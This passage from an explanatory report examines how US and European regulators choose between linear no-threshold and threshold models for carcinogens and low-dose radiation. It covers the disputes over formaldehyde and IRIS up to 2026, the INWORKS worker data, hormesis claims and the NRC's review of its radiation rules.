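The choice between a straight line and an uncertainty factor can greatly change the allowed dose. For the hypothetical chemical described earlier, the threshold method allowed a dose a hundred times higher than the one at which the straight line predicts a 1 in a million risk. A gap that large explains why companies are willing to pay for research into modes of action.

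#### Extra factors for children

The EPA had reason to think its usual method understated the risk to children. Standard animal tests start when the animals are several weeks old, but younger animals are usually more sensitive to carcinogens. Children's cells divide more often, which leaves less time to repair DNA. In some studies, exposure early in life carried about ten times the risk of a similar period of exposure later.

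The agency dealt with this in separate guidance, which it announced the same day in EPA (2005). For a chemical that causes mutations, if there are no specific data on its effects in the young, assessors multiply the risk from exposure before the age of 2 by 10, and the risk from exposure between 2 and 16 by 3. Someone who breathes the same concentration from birth to 70 then has an average factor of

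(2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1) ÷ 70 ≈ 1.7

A plant's estimated risk of 7 in 100,000 would rise to about 12 in 100,000, above the benzene rule's benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

The factors do not apply to chemicals with an unknown mode of action. The EPA considered including these chemicals but judged that the data were too limited and the possible modes too varied. It regarded the straight line as cautious enough for them. As a result, a poorly studied chemical can get a lower risk estimate than an equally potent known mutagen. If some of the poorly studied chemicals are also mutagens, the usual estimate understates the risk from childhood exposure to them.

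### Who has to prove what

Before 2005, assessors started with the linear model and looked for reasons to depart from it. The 2005 guidelines told them to start with all the evidence and use a default only to fill a gap, but in practice the evidence usually had gaps. The EPA uses the linear model whenever the evidence for a nonlinear mode of action is insufficient, even if nothing suggests that the chemical reacts with DNA. To avoid the default, a company therefore has to show how its product causes tumors, not just that it does not cause mutations.

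Existing assessments also stayed in place. According to TERA's *Risk Methods*, an overview of agencies' procedures, almost all the carcinogen assessments in the EPA's IRIS database rested on the 1986 guidelines. The EPA considers many of them still valid, and it continues to post the 2005 guidelines as its guidance to staff. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, a more recent paper, reports that the agency still typically assumes a straight-line dose response when nobody has worked out how a carcinogen acts.

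Industry critics thought the default was too hard to displace. Roger McClellan, who headed a toxicology institute funded by the chemical industry, sat on the 1994 committee. In a paper attached to its report, he and Warner North argued that the EPA should base its assessments on current scientific understanding. Other scientists objected that the agency relied on a strain of mouse unusually prone to liver tumours.

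Toxicologists have also questioned linear extrapolation for chemicals that do damage DNA. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* calls it a "worst-case scenario" and presents it as one option alongside the European method, which measures the margin between human exposure and a dose with a known effect. Linear extrapolation may be close to the truth, and so less of a worst case, when a chemical adds to a process that already causes cancers.

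*Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* points out that errors in measuring exposure can hide a threshold in studies of people. If a study wrongly places some heavily exposed people in its low-exposure group, that group will show extra disease even if low doses are harmless. The paper concludes that strong evidence for a threshold mode of action should outweigh a human study in which no threshold appears. Although it deals with effects other than cancer, the same statistical problem affects cancer studies. But this reasoning could also be used to dismiss the most relevant evidence against a mistaken threshold. It seems convincing only when independent evidence shows that the measurement errors are large enough to hide a threshold.

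Public health scientists, by contrast, worried about understating the risk. Adam Finkel, another member of the 1994 committee, argued for "plausible conservatism", under which the EPA would use scientifically supported models that were unlikely to seriously understate the risk. On this view, a scientifically respectable explanation may not be enough to justify relaxing a limit.

The pattern of research gives some support to this concern. According to the National Academies report, the EPA lowered its estimate of the risk in every departure from a default that the committee described, although new evidence could equally raise an estimate. For example, the EPA cut the unit risk of the solvent methylene chloride almost ninefold after studies suggested that the pathway that turns it into a carcinogen was less active in people than in mice. Later work on the uncertainties in that model suggested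 that a cautious agency should have raised the figure. Companies have an obvious motive to fund studies that might clear their products, while few people have the money or motive to look for evidence that the straight line underestimates the risk. The EPA itself warned that one mode of action may have more support simply because it has received more research funding.

A chemical can also have more than one mode of action. The guidelines give the example of a substance that causes tumours mainly by killing cells at high doses but by causing mutations at lower ones. Laboratory tests would then detect the cell killing, which has a threshold, but could easily miss the mutations, which do not. Assessors therefore cannot establish a threshold for cancer from evidence that a chemical kills cells unless they also have good evidence that it does not damage DNA.

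Keeping the burden of proof on those who claim a threshold seems reasonable. Manufacturers are well placed to study their own products, and if a claimed threshold is wrong, other people get cancer. But the policy could also harm health if it exaggerated the danger of chloroform and led waterworks to use too little chlorine to prevent infectious disease. The drinking water law reduces this risk by letting the EPA consider practical matters when it sets the enforceable limit.

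Variation among people raises doubt about the whole approach. A dose that kills no liver cells in a healthy young rat might kill some in a person whose liver is already damaged by alcohol or hepatitis. According to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, participants at a workshop on low doses thought the choice of curve should depend on how sensitivity varies in the population as well as on the chemical's mechanism, and almost all of them preferred linear extrapolation with no threshold. They also wanted to stop treating cancer separately from other diseases, which could extend linear extrapolation to many ordinary poisons that regulators had always assumed to have a safe dose.

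## 2005 to 2026: Disputes over thresholds for particular chemicals

The EPA has abandoned the linear model for few carcinogens since chloroform, though nobody seems to have published a count of how often the 2005 guidelines led it to do so. In 2010 it accepted a nonlinear explanation for ethylene glycol monobutyl ether, a solvent in cleaning products. The solvent bursts red blood cells in mice, and iron from the broken cells damages the liver, where tumours then develop. Human red cells are much more resistant, so the agency concluded that a dose too low to cause the early damage would not cause cancer either.

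More often the EPA kept the linear no-threshold model. In 2013 it decided there was too little evidence that 1,4-dioxane, another solvent, causes liver tumours only by killing cells. In 2024 it treated hexavalent chromium, a toxic form of the metal, as a mutagen, although industry-funded research pointed to cell damage in the gut as the cause of tumours. Health Canada had reviewed much of the same research in 2016 and used a threshold model to set its drinking-water limit.

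### A threshold for each person but none for the population

While companies tried to establish thresholds for carcinogens, a National Research Council committee questioned whether other toxic chemicals had them. Its 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, argued that a varied population may have no threshold even if every person in it does, because some people are already ill or close to becoming ill.

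Suppose a chemical damages the liver, and each of a million people can take a certain extra dose before falling ill. These invented figures compare a population with existing liver disease to one in which everybody starts healthy:

| Extra dose a person can take | People, with existing disease | People, all healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None (already ill) | 10,000 | 0 |
| Up to 1 unit | 400 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 units | 9,600 | 0 |
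| 10 to 100 units | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| More than 100 units | 800,000 | 800,000 |

A dose of 1 unit makes 400 people ill in the first population. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dose of 0.1 makes 40 people ill and 0.01 makes 4 ill. The response is a straight line through zero, although every individual has a threshold. In the second population, nobody falls ill until the dose passes 10 units, so a regulator could find a safe level.

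The committee suggested redefining the reference dose as the dose that carries a stated risk, such as 1 in 100,000. In the first population, that risk is 10 people in a million, and the dose that carries it is 0.025 units. Regulators would then have to choose an acceptable risk for ordinary poisons as well as for carcinogens. The EPA did not generally adopt the idea and still issues reference doses in the old form.

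Rhomberg and colleagues disagreed in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (2011). They argued that variation between people broadens the dose-response curve but does not make it straight. For example, if half of all people fall ill at 100 units on a probit curve with a slope of 1, then 2.3% fall ill at 1 unit, 0.13% at 0.1 and 0.003% at 0.01. People vary widely in this example, yet each tenfold cut in dose below 1 unit reduces the risk more than tenfold.

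This is right about variation alone. The first population's response is linear because other causes are already making people ill through the same process, so some are close to becoming ill. Rhomberg and colleagues accepted that a chemical could add to such a process, as Crump and colleagues had argued for cancer. But they did not expect this for most other diseases and wanted evidence in each case. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about what to assume when nobody knows whether the chemical and the existing disease share a process.

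### Formaldehyde in rats and in workers

The largest recent dispute concerns formaldehyde, a gas that industry uses to make resins, glues and wood panels. Fires, car engines and the human body also produce it.

Rats that breathe a lot of formaldehyde can develop nasal cancer. In an experiment that Monticello and colleagues published in 1996, no rat developed it at 2 parts per million (ppm) or below. About 1% did at 6 ppm, 22% at 10 ppm and 47% at 15 ppm. A straight line from the highest dose to zero would predict 19% at 6 ppm, so the dose-response curve clearly bends. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the curve's shape at lower doses. A straight line from 1% at 6 ppm to zero would predict 0.3% at 2 ppm, and at that rate a group of 90 rats would have no tumours about three times in four.

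One explanation for the bend is cell killing, as with chloroform, but in the lining of the nose. Formaldehyde also reacts directly with DNA, which chloroform is not thought to do, so it could cause some mutations at concentrations too low to kill cells. Supporters of a threshold reply that cells constantly make formaldehyde themselves and repair the damage it causes, and that a little more from the air hardly matters. But if the body's own formaldehyde already causes a few cancers, the background argument favours a straight line.

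Some studies of embalmers and factory workers found more myeloid leukaemia, a cancer that starts in the bone marrow, among those with higher exposures to formaldehyde. Inhaled formaldehyde reacts so quickly that very little gets past the nose and throat, and nobody has shown convincingly how it could affect the marrow. The International Agency for Research on Cancer and the US National Toxicology Program both accept the link, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA’s Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*.

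The EPA's IRIS programme finished its own assessment of formaldehyde in August 2024. It assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line with exposure, and used data on upper throat cancer in exposed workers to calculate a unit risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 for each microgram per cubic metre. The news organisation ProPublica reported that IRIS scientists also estimated the leukaemia risk but left it out of the final figure because of internal disagreement about its certainty. With leukaemia included, the average American's estimated lifetime cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air rises from 20 to 77 in a million.

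### From a cancer slope to an irritation limit

In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the EPA published its evaluation of formaldehyde under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. The law requires the agency to decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". The EPA found that formaldehyde did, and that 58 of the 63 uses it examined contributed significantly to that risk. Most of these findings were based on irritation and skin allergy. The agency also used the IRIS value to find cancer risks to workers in 44 uses.

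Eleven months later, under the Trump administration, the agency proposed to drop the IRIS value. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) still accepts that formaldehyde causes cancer at high enough concentrations over a long enough time, but argues that it irritates the eyes and nose at concentrations below those that damage nasal cells. If so, a limit that prevents irritation would also prevent cancer, and the agency would not need a separate cancer estimate.

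The irritation limit comes from experiments in which volunteers sat in chambers and breathed measured amounts of the gas. In January 2025 the EPA divided a starting point of 0.5 ppm by an uncertainty factor of 3, to protect people more sensitive than the volunteers, which gave about 0.17 ppm. The draft lowers the starting point to 0.3 ppm because hypersensitive volunteers in one study reported irritation at that level with short peaks of 0.6 ppm. It also reduces the uncertainty factor to 1, so the permitted level rises to 0.3 ppm, 1.8 times the January 2025 figure.

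The EPA divides the starting point by the exposure to get the margin of exposure, and finds a risk if the margin is smaller than the uncertainty factor. For lawn and garden products, the agency's high estimate of workers' exposure is about 0.17 ppm. The old margin was 0.5 ÷ 0.17, or 2.95, just below the required 3. The new margin is 0.3 ÷ 0.17, or 1.77, which is well above the now required 1, so the same exposure no longer counts as a risk.

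The EPA no longer counts inhalation as a risk to workers in five categories of formaldehyde use, including laboratory chemicals and recycling. It still lists all five as risks because of skin contact, although ProPublica described the change as a reversal of the risk finding for those uses.

For cancer, the change is far greater than a factor of 1.8. A concentration of 0.3 ppm is about 370 micrograms per cubic metre. Based on the IRIS value, breathing that concentration for a lifetime carries a cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000, some 40 times the benzene rule's upper benchmark. Few people would breathe that much for a lifetime, but the new method also treats any lower exposure as free of cancer risk. In January 2025 the EPA had reported cancer risks above 1 in a million in some communities, especially near plants that release the gas, although it did not count them towards its finding of unreasonable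 risk. EPA's *Revised Draft Executive Summary of the Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* (2025) states that, because outdoor air near the plants does not cause irritation, "there is also no chronic or cancer inhalation risk".

### The case for the draft and the case against it

The EPA says it is following its scientific advisers. Its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals reviewed the evaluation in 2024 and advised against using the IRIS cancer value. The committee reported that most of the information it received "supported a threshold approach", and that the agency could consider irritation as a starting point that would protect against later effects, including cancer. A second panel, the Human Studies Review Board, thought a factor of 1 was enough for irritation. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, supports the draft on similar grounds and prefers controlled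 experiments on people to observational studies.

Lawyers from a firm that advises chemical companies argue in National Law Review's *EPA Begins Public Comment Period on Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) that formaldehyde is so common that cancer of the upper throat would be much more frequent if the IRIS value were right. This does not follow for outdoor air. A lifetime risk of 20 in a million for 330 million people comes to about 94 cases a year, and the United States has up to about 3,000 cases of this cancer a year from all causes. If people's exposure indoors were ten times as high, the linear model would predict more than 900 cases a year, which would be harder to overlook. The argument therefore has some force for indoor air, but it cannot distinguish a threshold from a linear response with a gentler slope.

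Critics say the EPA had already examined and rejected the threshold proposal. ProPublica reports that a National Academies committee supported that decision. The EPA now replies that this committee did not assess the hazard itself, whereas the other two panels examined the studies in detail. California's environmental health office, OEHHA (2026), called the new approach unprotective and inconsistent with the EPA's own cancer guidelines. A university group, UCSF PRHE, called it a "profound departure" from the earlier findings. The states that joined California's objection complained that the EPA was ignoring exposures too low to cause irritation but still harmful over many years.

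ProPublica also notes that two senior officials in the EPA office responsible for the draft, Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, used to work for the American Chemistry Council, and that Dekleva lobbied the agency for the threshold approach in 2022. The EPA says its ethics advisers approved their involvement. Their careers are a reason to check the draft's reasoning closely, but they are not evidence about how formaldehyde affects the nose.

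The EPA's own table of chamber studies contradicts its statement that none of them found any effect from steady exposure at 0.5 ppm or below. The table lists an experiment by Andersen and Mølhave, published in 1983, in which volunteers felt no discomfort at 0.24 or 0.4 ppm during the first two hours but did during the next three. This result makes 0.3 ppm doubtful as a threshold even for irritation, and it weakens the agency's claim that concentration matters much more than length of exposure.

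The EPA cites the World Health Organization in support of a threshold for cancer. The WHO did take that view in 2010, but its guideline for indoor air was 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre (about 0.08 ppm), roughly a quarter of the EPA's proposed level.

A factor of 1 raises the problem that the 2009 committee had described, because it assumes that nobody is appreciably more sensitive than the volunteers. The EPA has some evidence for this assumption, since the volunteers included hypersensitive people and reviewers have not found asthmatics or children to be more easily irritated. But how soon a person's eyes sting may be unrelated to how well their cells repair DNA.

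The evidence that formaldehyde's dose-response curve for nasal cancer bends is strong, and keeping people below the level that damages cells probably prevents most of the nasal risk. The case for a threshold is much weaker for leukaemia. If formaldehyde causes leukaemia, it could do so without first irritating the nose, and a limit based on irritation would protect the bone marrow only by chance. The EPA could have reported the threshold estimate beside the linear one, as its 2005 guidelines allow, and let the officials responsible for the rule explain which they used.

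The proposal remains a draft. Comments closed on 2 February 2026, and in September EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* page still listed the draft as the latest step. The agency has declined to seek further peer review. It should have proposed a rule on formaldehyde by 3 January 2026, a year after the original evaluation, but CDX's *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda*, a summary of the agency's plans, lists the rule as not yet proposed. EPA's *SBAR Panel* page gives 13 July 2026 as the date for convening a panel of small businesses but gives no completion date.

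### The April 2026 memo on IRIS

Formaldehyde appears to be the first chemical for which the EPA rejected a finished IRIS value in a TSCA evaluation. On 27 April 2026 the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told every office to reconsider its use of such values. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), he objected that Congress had never authorised the IRIS programme and that one value could not suit every law. He also relayed complaints that IRIS made a cautious assumption at each step, so the final "safe" level could be far below what occurs in nature.

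Cautious assumptions do multiply, so four steps that each overstate the risk threefold together overstate it 81-fold. But not every step overstates the risk, as the missing leukaemia figure for formaldehyde shows. A safe level below natural levels is not necessarily wrong either, because natural exposure may itself cause some cancers. In his main example, ethylene oxide, Fotouhi takes a possible error of up to fivefold in the IRIS value and calls the gas "five times safer", which treats the largest possible correction as the actual one.

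The memo makes several changes in practice:

- The EPA's air, water, waste and chemicals offices will make their own estimates of how dangerous a substance is, including the choice of dose-response curve.
- Offices that have used IRIS values should review those decisions and consider whether to change them.
- The IRIS website will carry a warning that its values are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits.
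- States and other outside users should consider similar reviews.

Existing assessments stay public, and Fotouhi did not withdraw the 2005 guidelines, but he provided no replacement values. Targ, Leopold and colleagues write in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (2026) that three of the EPA's best-known programmes have relied on IRIS: toxic waste clean-ups, drinking-water goals and risk reviews for hazardous air pollutants. The lawyers expect companies to ask which value now applies to pending decisions, and warn that different offices could adopt different standards. A new office under the Administrator is supposed to coordinate them.

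Fotouhi reasonably points out that the pesticide and chemicals offices already do much of this work themselves. He also says that reconciling IRIS values with particular laws has delayed some regulations. NAM, the manufacturers' association, welcomed the memo for these "fit-for-purpose" assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* counts more than 500 finished assessments that offices may now avoid using, and notes that the National Academies had endorsed the use of IRIS values. Scientists told ProPublica that the reviews could reopen long-settled limits, such as the one for arsenic in drinking water.

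The memo also revives the worry behind the Red Book's published defaults, that officials might pick a model to fit a decision they had already made. Fotouhi classes the shape of the dose-response curve among the "science policy judgments" that each regulatory office should make for its own purposes. An office that wants a looser limit could then choose the curve that gives one. ProPublica found that only eight of the 55 scientists who worked on recent IRIS assessments were still in their jobs after the EPA's reorganisation, so few specialists remain to object. The Office of Research and Development housed the IRIS programme until February 2026, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026).

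### The European margin of exposure

For carcinogens that damage DNA, the European Food Safety Authority compares people's intake with the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals. It looks for that dose to be at least 10,000 times the intake, an approach that avoids choosing a dose-response curve.

The figure of 10,000 is the product of four factors of 10. Two are the usual factors for ordinary poisons. The third covers variation in how well people repair DNA and control cell division. The fourth is included because the starting dose causes tumours.

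A margin converts easily into a linear risk. If the starting dose carries a 10% risk and risk falls in proportion to dose, then

excess lifetime risk = 0.1 ÷ margin of exposure

In 2015 the Authority assessed acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food. The starting dose was 0.17 mg/kg a day and an average adult ate about 0.0004 mg/kg a day, a margin of 425. The Authority called this a concern. It did not have to publish or defend a risk estimate, but the straight-line model gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 4,000 at that intake.

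The method ranks substances well and does not require proof of a mode of action. The Authority does not say how many cancers to expect, so governments have to decide what to do about a margin of 425. In 2025 the Authority's Scientific Committee issued a further statement on how assessors should use and interpret the margin.

The EPA also calls its formaldehyde calculation a margin of exposure, but it starts from an irritation level that it regards as harmless and requires a margin of only 1. The European food method, applied to the rat data, would start from the dose that causes tumours in 10% of rats, which is between 6 and 10 ppm, and require a margin of 10,000. Even starting from 10 ppm, this gives 0.001 ppm, a three-hundredth of the EPA's proposed level.

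European regulators, however, do not treat formaldehyde in air that way. The European Union's workplace limit is 0.3 ppm averaged over eight hours, the same concentration as in the EPA's draft. The match supports the EPA's view that a threshold is scientifically defensible, but the European limit covers adults during a working day, while the EPA would apply its figure to everyone and to exposures of any length.

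### What a declared threshold does in law

As with chloroform, an agency that declares that a carcinogen has a threshold can again set a safe level with an ordinary safety margin, and nobody has to defend a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million as acceptable.

The choice between a linear model and a threshold also changes the expected number of cancers. Under the linear model, formaldehyde in outdoor air causes an estimated 94 or so cancers a year. With a threshold of 0.3 ppm, the estimate falls to zero, so reducing formaldehyde would have no cancer benefit to weigh against the cost. If the threshold is wrong, the estimate leaves out cancers that still occur.

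A threshold can also limit state regulation. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* explains that when the EPA finds a use of a chemical safe under TSCA, states generally cannot restrict it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's rule on the solvent methylene chloride and held that the EPA must judge each use separately instead of the chemical as a whole. The agency sent a rule with the same requirement for White House review in November, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). With a higher permitted level, the EPA could then find particular uses safe, which would stop California from regulating them, even while the agency considers other uses of the same chemical dangerous.

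The argument shifts from how many cancers to accept to how the chemical causes them. This helps because experiments can answer some questions about cells, but they cannot determine what risk is acceptable. It also makes the argument harder for the public to join. People who live beside a plant can say whether they think a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer is too high, but they can hardly judge whether cell death comes before mutation in a rat's nose. Companies also pay for much of the research on such questions.

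NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) predicts that hexavalent chromium may be next. The EPA could change its position without a new discovery, since Health Canada accepted the threshold explanation for drinking water ten years ago. Under the April memo, the water office could reach the same conclusion for tap water while the air office kept using a linear no-threshold model for factory emissions.

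## 2005 to 2026: Low-dose radiation studies and the regulators' response

The argument about formaldehyde depends largely on tumours in rats, but radiation researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people with known or estimated doses, many of them low. This evidence still has not settled the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses.

In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and the use of radioactive materials in industry and medicine, proposed a rule titled *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The rule would keep the linear model but drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are already within the legal limits.

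Scientists measure absorbed radiation in grays (Gy). For X-rays and gamma rays, which matter most here, one gray is about one sievert (Sv). American rules use the rem, a hundredth of a sievert. The average American receives about 6 millisieverts (mSv) a year, half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

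### How small a risk a study can detect

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and other blood cancers. The main estimate from the largest recent study of nuclear workers is that radiation raises the death rate from solid cancers by 52% per gray. At that rate, a dose of 10 mSv would raise a person's chance of dying of one from 20% to about 20.1%.

The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The figures are for a study that compares equal numbers of exposed and unexposed people and follows everyone until death.

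| Extra dose | Chance of dying of a solid cancer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| 100 mSv | 21.0% | 24,000 |
| 10 mSv | 20.1% | 2.3 million |
| 1 mSv | 20.01% | 230 million |

A study needs about a hundred times as many people for each tenfold cut in dose. The last row is for 1 mSv, the most that a licensed facility may give a member of the public in a year. Measuring the risk at that limit would take more people than live in the United States, so no study of this kind can do it.

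A larger study reduces chance error but not bias. Suppose smokers die of solid cancers at twice the rate of non-smokers. If 30% of low-dose workers and 31.5% of high-dose workers smoke, the high-dose group's death rate from solid cancers will be about 1% higher even if radiation is harmless. A real effect of 20 mSv would be about the same size.

Errors in the recorded doses can also make the estimated risk too high or too low. If workers' badges recorded only half the radiation they received, the estimated risk per unit of radiation would be twice the true risk. Random errors usually make the estimate too low, because they mix up heavily and lightly exposed people. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* describes a study of 407,391 nuclear workers in 15 countries that found significantly more cancer deaths at higher doses. The result was no longer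 statistically significant when researchers left out the Canadian workers, whose doses were uncertain.

### The bomb survivors

The Life Span Study has followed about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) wrote that the survivors' risk of solid cancer is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. At lower doses, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

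A table in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* gives a recent estimate from this cohort of a 44% increase in risk per gray (95% confidence interval: 35% to 54%). Such estimates are based mostly on data from people with fairly high doses.

Some analyses of the survivors have found that the curve bends upward, as a linear-quadratic curve does. A straight line drawn from a high dose to zero would then overstate the risk at small doses. If the linear and squared terms contribute equally to the risk at 1 Gy, for example, a line from that point to zero is twice as steep as the true curve near zero. Radiation scientists often allow for this by dividing the high-dose slope by a correction factor, which also accounts for the possibility that slow exposure does less harm. The NRC acknowledges that the right value of this factor is uncertain and a matter of judgment.

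Two expert reviews came to different conclusions. The National Academy of Sciences' seventh report on the biological effects of ionizing radiation, BEIR VII (2006), found that the evidence was consistent with a linear relationship without a threshold, and that even low doses, defined as those up to about 100 mSv, would probably carry some risk. In 2005, the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine had expressed "doubts on the validity" of using the model to estimate cancer risk at low doses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), a decision on whether to abandon the model, cites both reports.

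The French academies still thought the linear model could be useful in practice for judging protection rules above 10 mSv. The two reviews therefore differed less on how to regulate than on whether to use the model to predict cancers.

The biological argument for the linear no-threshold model is still a version of the single-hit theory. Radiation passes through tissue in separate tracks, and at very low doses most cells receive one track or none. The EPA told the NRC in 2015 that even one track can cause complex damage that cells often repair incorrectly.

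This argument is stronger than those supporters of linearity have for most chemicals, but it applies most directly to mutations. Cells also have ways of stopping a mutation from becoming a cancer, and these might work better at low doses. NRC staff argued in 2012 that such defences are efficient but can fail, and that there was no reason to think they worked differently against radiation-induced tumours than against spontaneous ones.

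### 310,000 nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) avoids one weakness of the bomb data by studying people who received small doses over many years. Its 2023 results cover 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States who wore radiation badges. By the end of the study 103,553 of them had died, 28,089 from solid cancers.

The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. The researchers ignored any dose received in the ten years before death, because solid cancers take time to develop. Few workers received a dose close to a gray. In an earlier round of the study, the average total dose among exposed workers was about 21 mGy and the median was about 4 mGy. At that average dose, the death rate from these cancers would be about 1% higher.

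The researchers also repeated the analysis using only lower total doses. 2 Minute Medicine's *cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, a summary for doctors, gives the results:

| Total doses included | Increase in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
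| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |

The usual straight line may understate the risk of small doses, but these figures don't establish that, because the intervals overlap and the groups differ in more than dose. In a still narrower dose range, the estimate was 130% per gray, with an interval from −133% to 406%, which is consistent with a protective effect, no effect or a very steep increase in risk.

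Smoking and asbestos could have affected the results. ARPANSA's *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* (2023), a review by Australia's radiation regulator, explains that the researchers checked this by excluding deaths from lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lungs. The estimate changed only modestly. An earlier study of nearly 120,000 American workers, who are also in INWORKS, found a significant link between dose and cancers unrelated to smoking. These checks make smoking an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, though they cannot rule out every other difference between workers.

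The results also help test whether slow exposure is safer. In Russell's mice, slow exposure caused between a quarter and a third as many mutations as fast exposure. If it reduced human cancer by the same proportion, the survivors' 44% per gray would fall to between 11% and 15% for nuclear workers, below the INWORKS interval. However, the survivors included children and many more women, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

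The British evidence is more compatible with slow exposure being less harmful than the same dose received quickly. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) covered 167,003 workers, followed for an average of 32 years. Deaths from all cancers except leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert, with an interval of 6% to 53%. The study does not independently confirm INWORKS, because the two share many of the same workers.

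A single figure per gray can also miss changes over time. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) examines how radiation's effect on cancer deaths varies with time among the INWORKS workers.

#### Room for a small threshold

A good fit to a straight line cannot rule out a small threshold. If radiation had no effect up to 10 mGy and then raised the death rate from solid cancers at the INWORKS slope, workers with a total dose of 100 mGy would have a 4.7% higher death rate from those cancers, instead of the 5.2% that the no-threshold line predicts. Distinguishing the two would take millions of people, about as many as detecting the effect of 10 mGy.

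In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, thought that studies of people probably could not prove the no-threshold assumption at low doses, but it found that most of them were consistent with it.

Human data are more useful for setting an upper limit on a possible threshold. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of studies at doses up to 10 rem (100 mSv). According to that analysis, a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv).

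### The case for hormesis

Supporters of hormesis suggest that small doses of radiation protect people by stimulating DNA repair or the immune system. Experiments on cells and animals sometimes show protective responses, but a cell can repair more damage after a small dose and still be worse off than if it had received none. BEIR VII acknowledged these responses but concluded that most of the experimental evidence did not support an overall benefit.

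The human evidence includes several studies that found less cancer in places with more natural radiation. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* cautions that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

The same review describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for radon, a radioactive gas. Its residents had unusually low death rates from cancer, especially lung cancer. People in Beppu, a spa town with much less radon, did not, which suggested that radon protected against cancer. Six years later, researchers divided Misasa's residents into two groups by the amount of radon in their homes and found no difference in cancer deaths. If radon were protective, the group that breathed more of it should have had fewer cancer deaths.

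Nuclear workers tend to be healthier than the general population, as do workers in many other occupations, because people need to be reasonably healthy to get and keep a job. Their good health can also look like evidence for hormesis. Ganesh (2009), in *News and Events*, reports lower overall mortality among 175,000 British radiation workers. Comparing workers with one another largely avoids this problem, and those with higher doses had more cancer.

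### The petitions of 2015

In February 2015, Carol Marcus, Mark Miller and Mohan Doss, with several colleagues, sent the NRC three similar petitions asking it to stop basing its rules on the linear no-threshold model, remove ALARA, and let workers receive up to 100 mSv a year if the exposure was spread out. They wanted the same limit for the public, including children and pregnant women. Marcus argued that the public should not be deprived of "the benefits of low dose radiation."

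Raising the public limit from 1 to 100 mSv a year would have exposed people to a large risk if hormesis were wrong. At the risk of 5% per sievert used earlier for bomb fallout, a person exposed at the new limit for ten years would have about a 5% chance of dying from cancer caused by the radiation.

The NRC received 635 distinct comments, 535 of them against the petitions. The National Cancer Institute complained that the petitioners had cited evidence selectively, sometimes using old analyses that newer studies of the same people contradicted. One member of the public objected that a plant's neighbours, unlike nuclear workers who choose their jobs, have not agreed to be exposed.

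When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied the petitions in August 2021, it said it used the linear model as a basis for rules that provide "adequate protection", the standard in the Atomic Energy Act, and not to assess the actual risk of low doses. It saw no convincing evidence of a threshold that would justify a change. The Commission's use of the model is a policy, like the EPA's linear default, and a lack of proof at low doses does not refute it.

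The petitioners had also said the rules had an enormous cost. The NRC replied that its rules, including ALARA, were worth their cost, and that it had to provide adequate protection whatever the cost.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and directed the NRC to rewrite its rules. The order required the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". Under a determinate limit, any dose below the limit is considered acceptable without further precautions.

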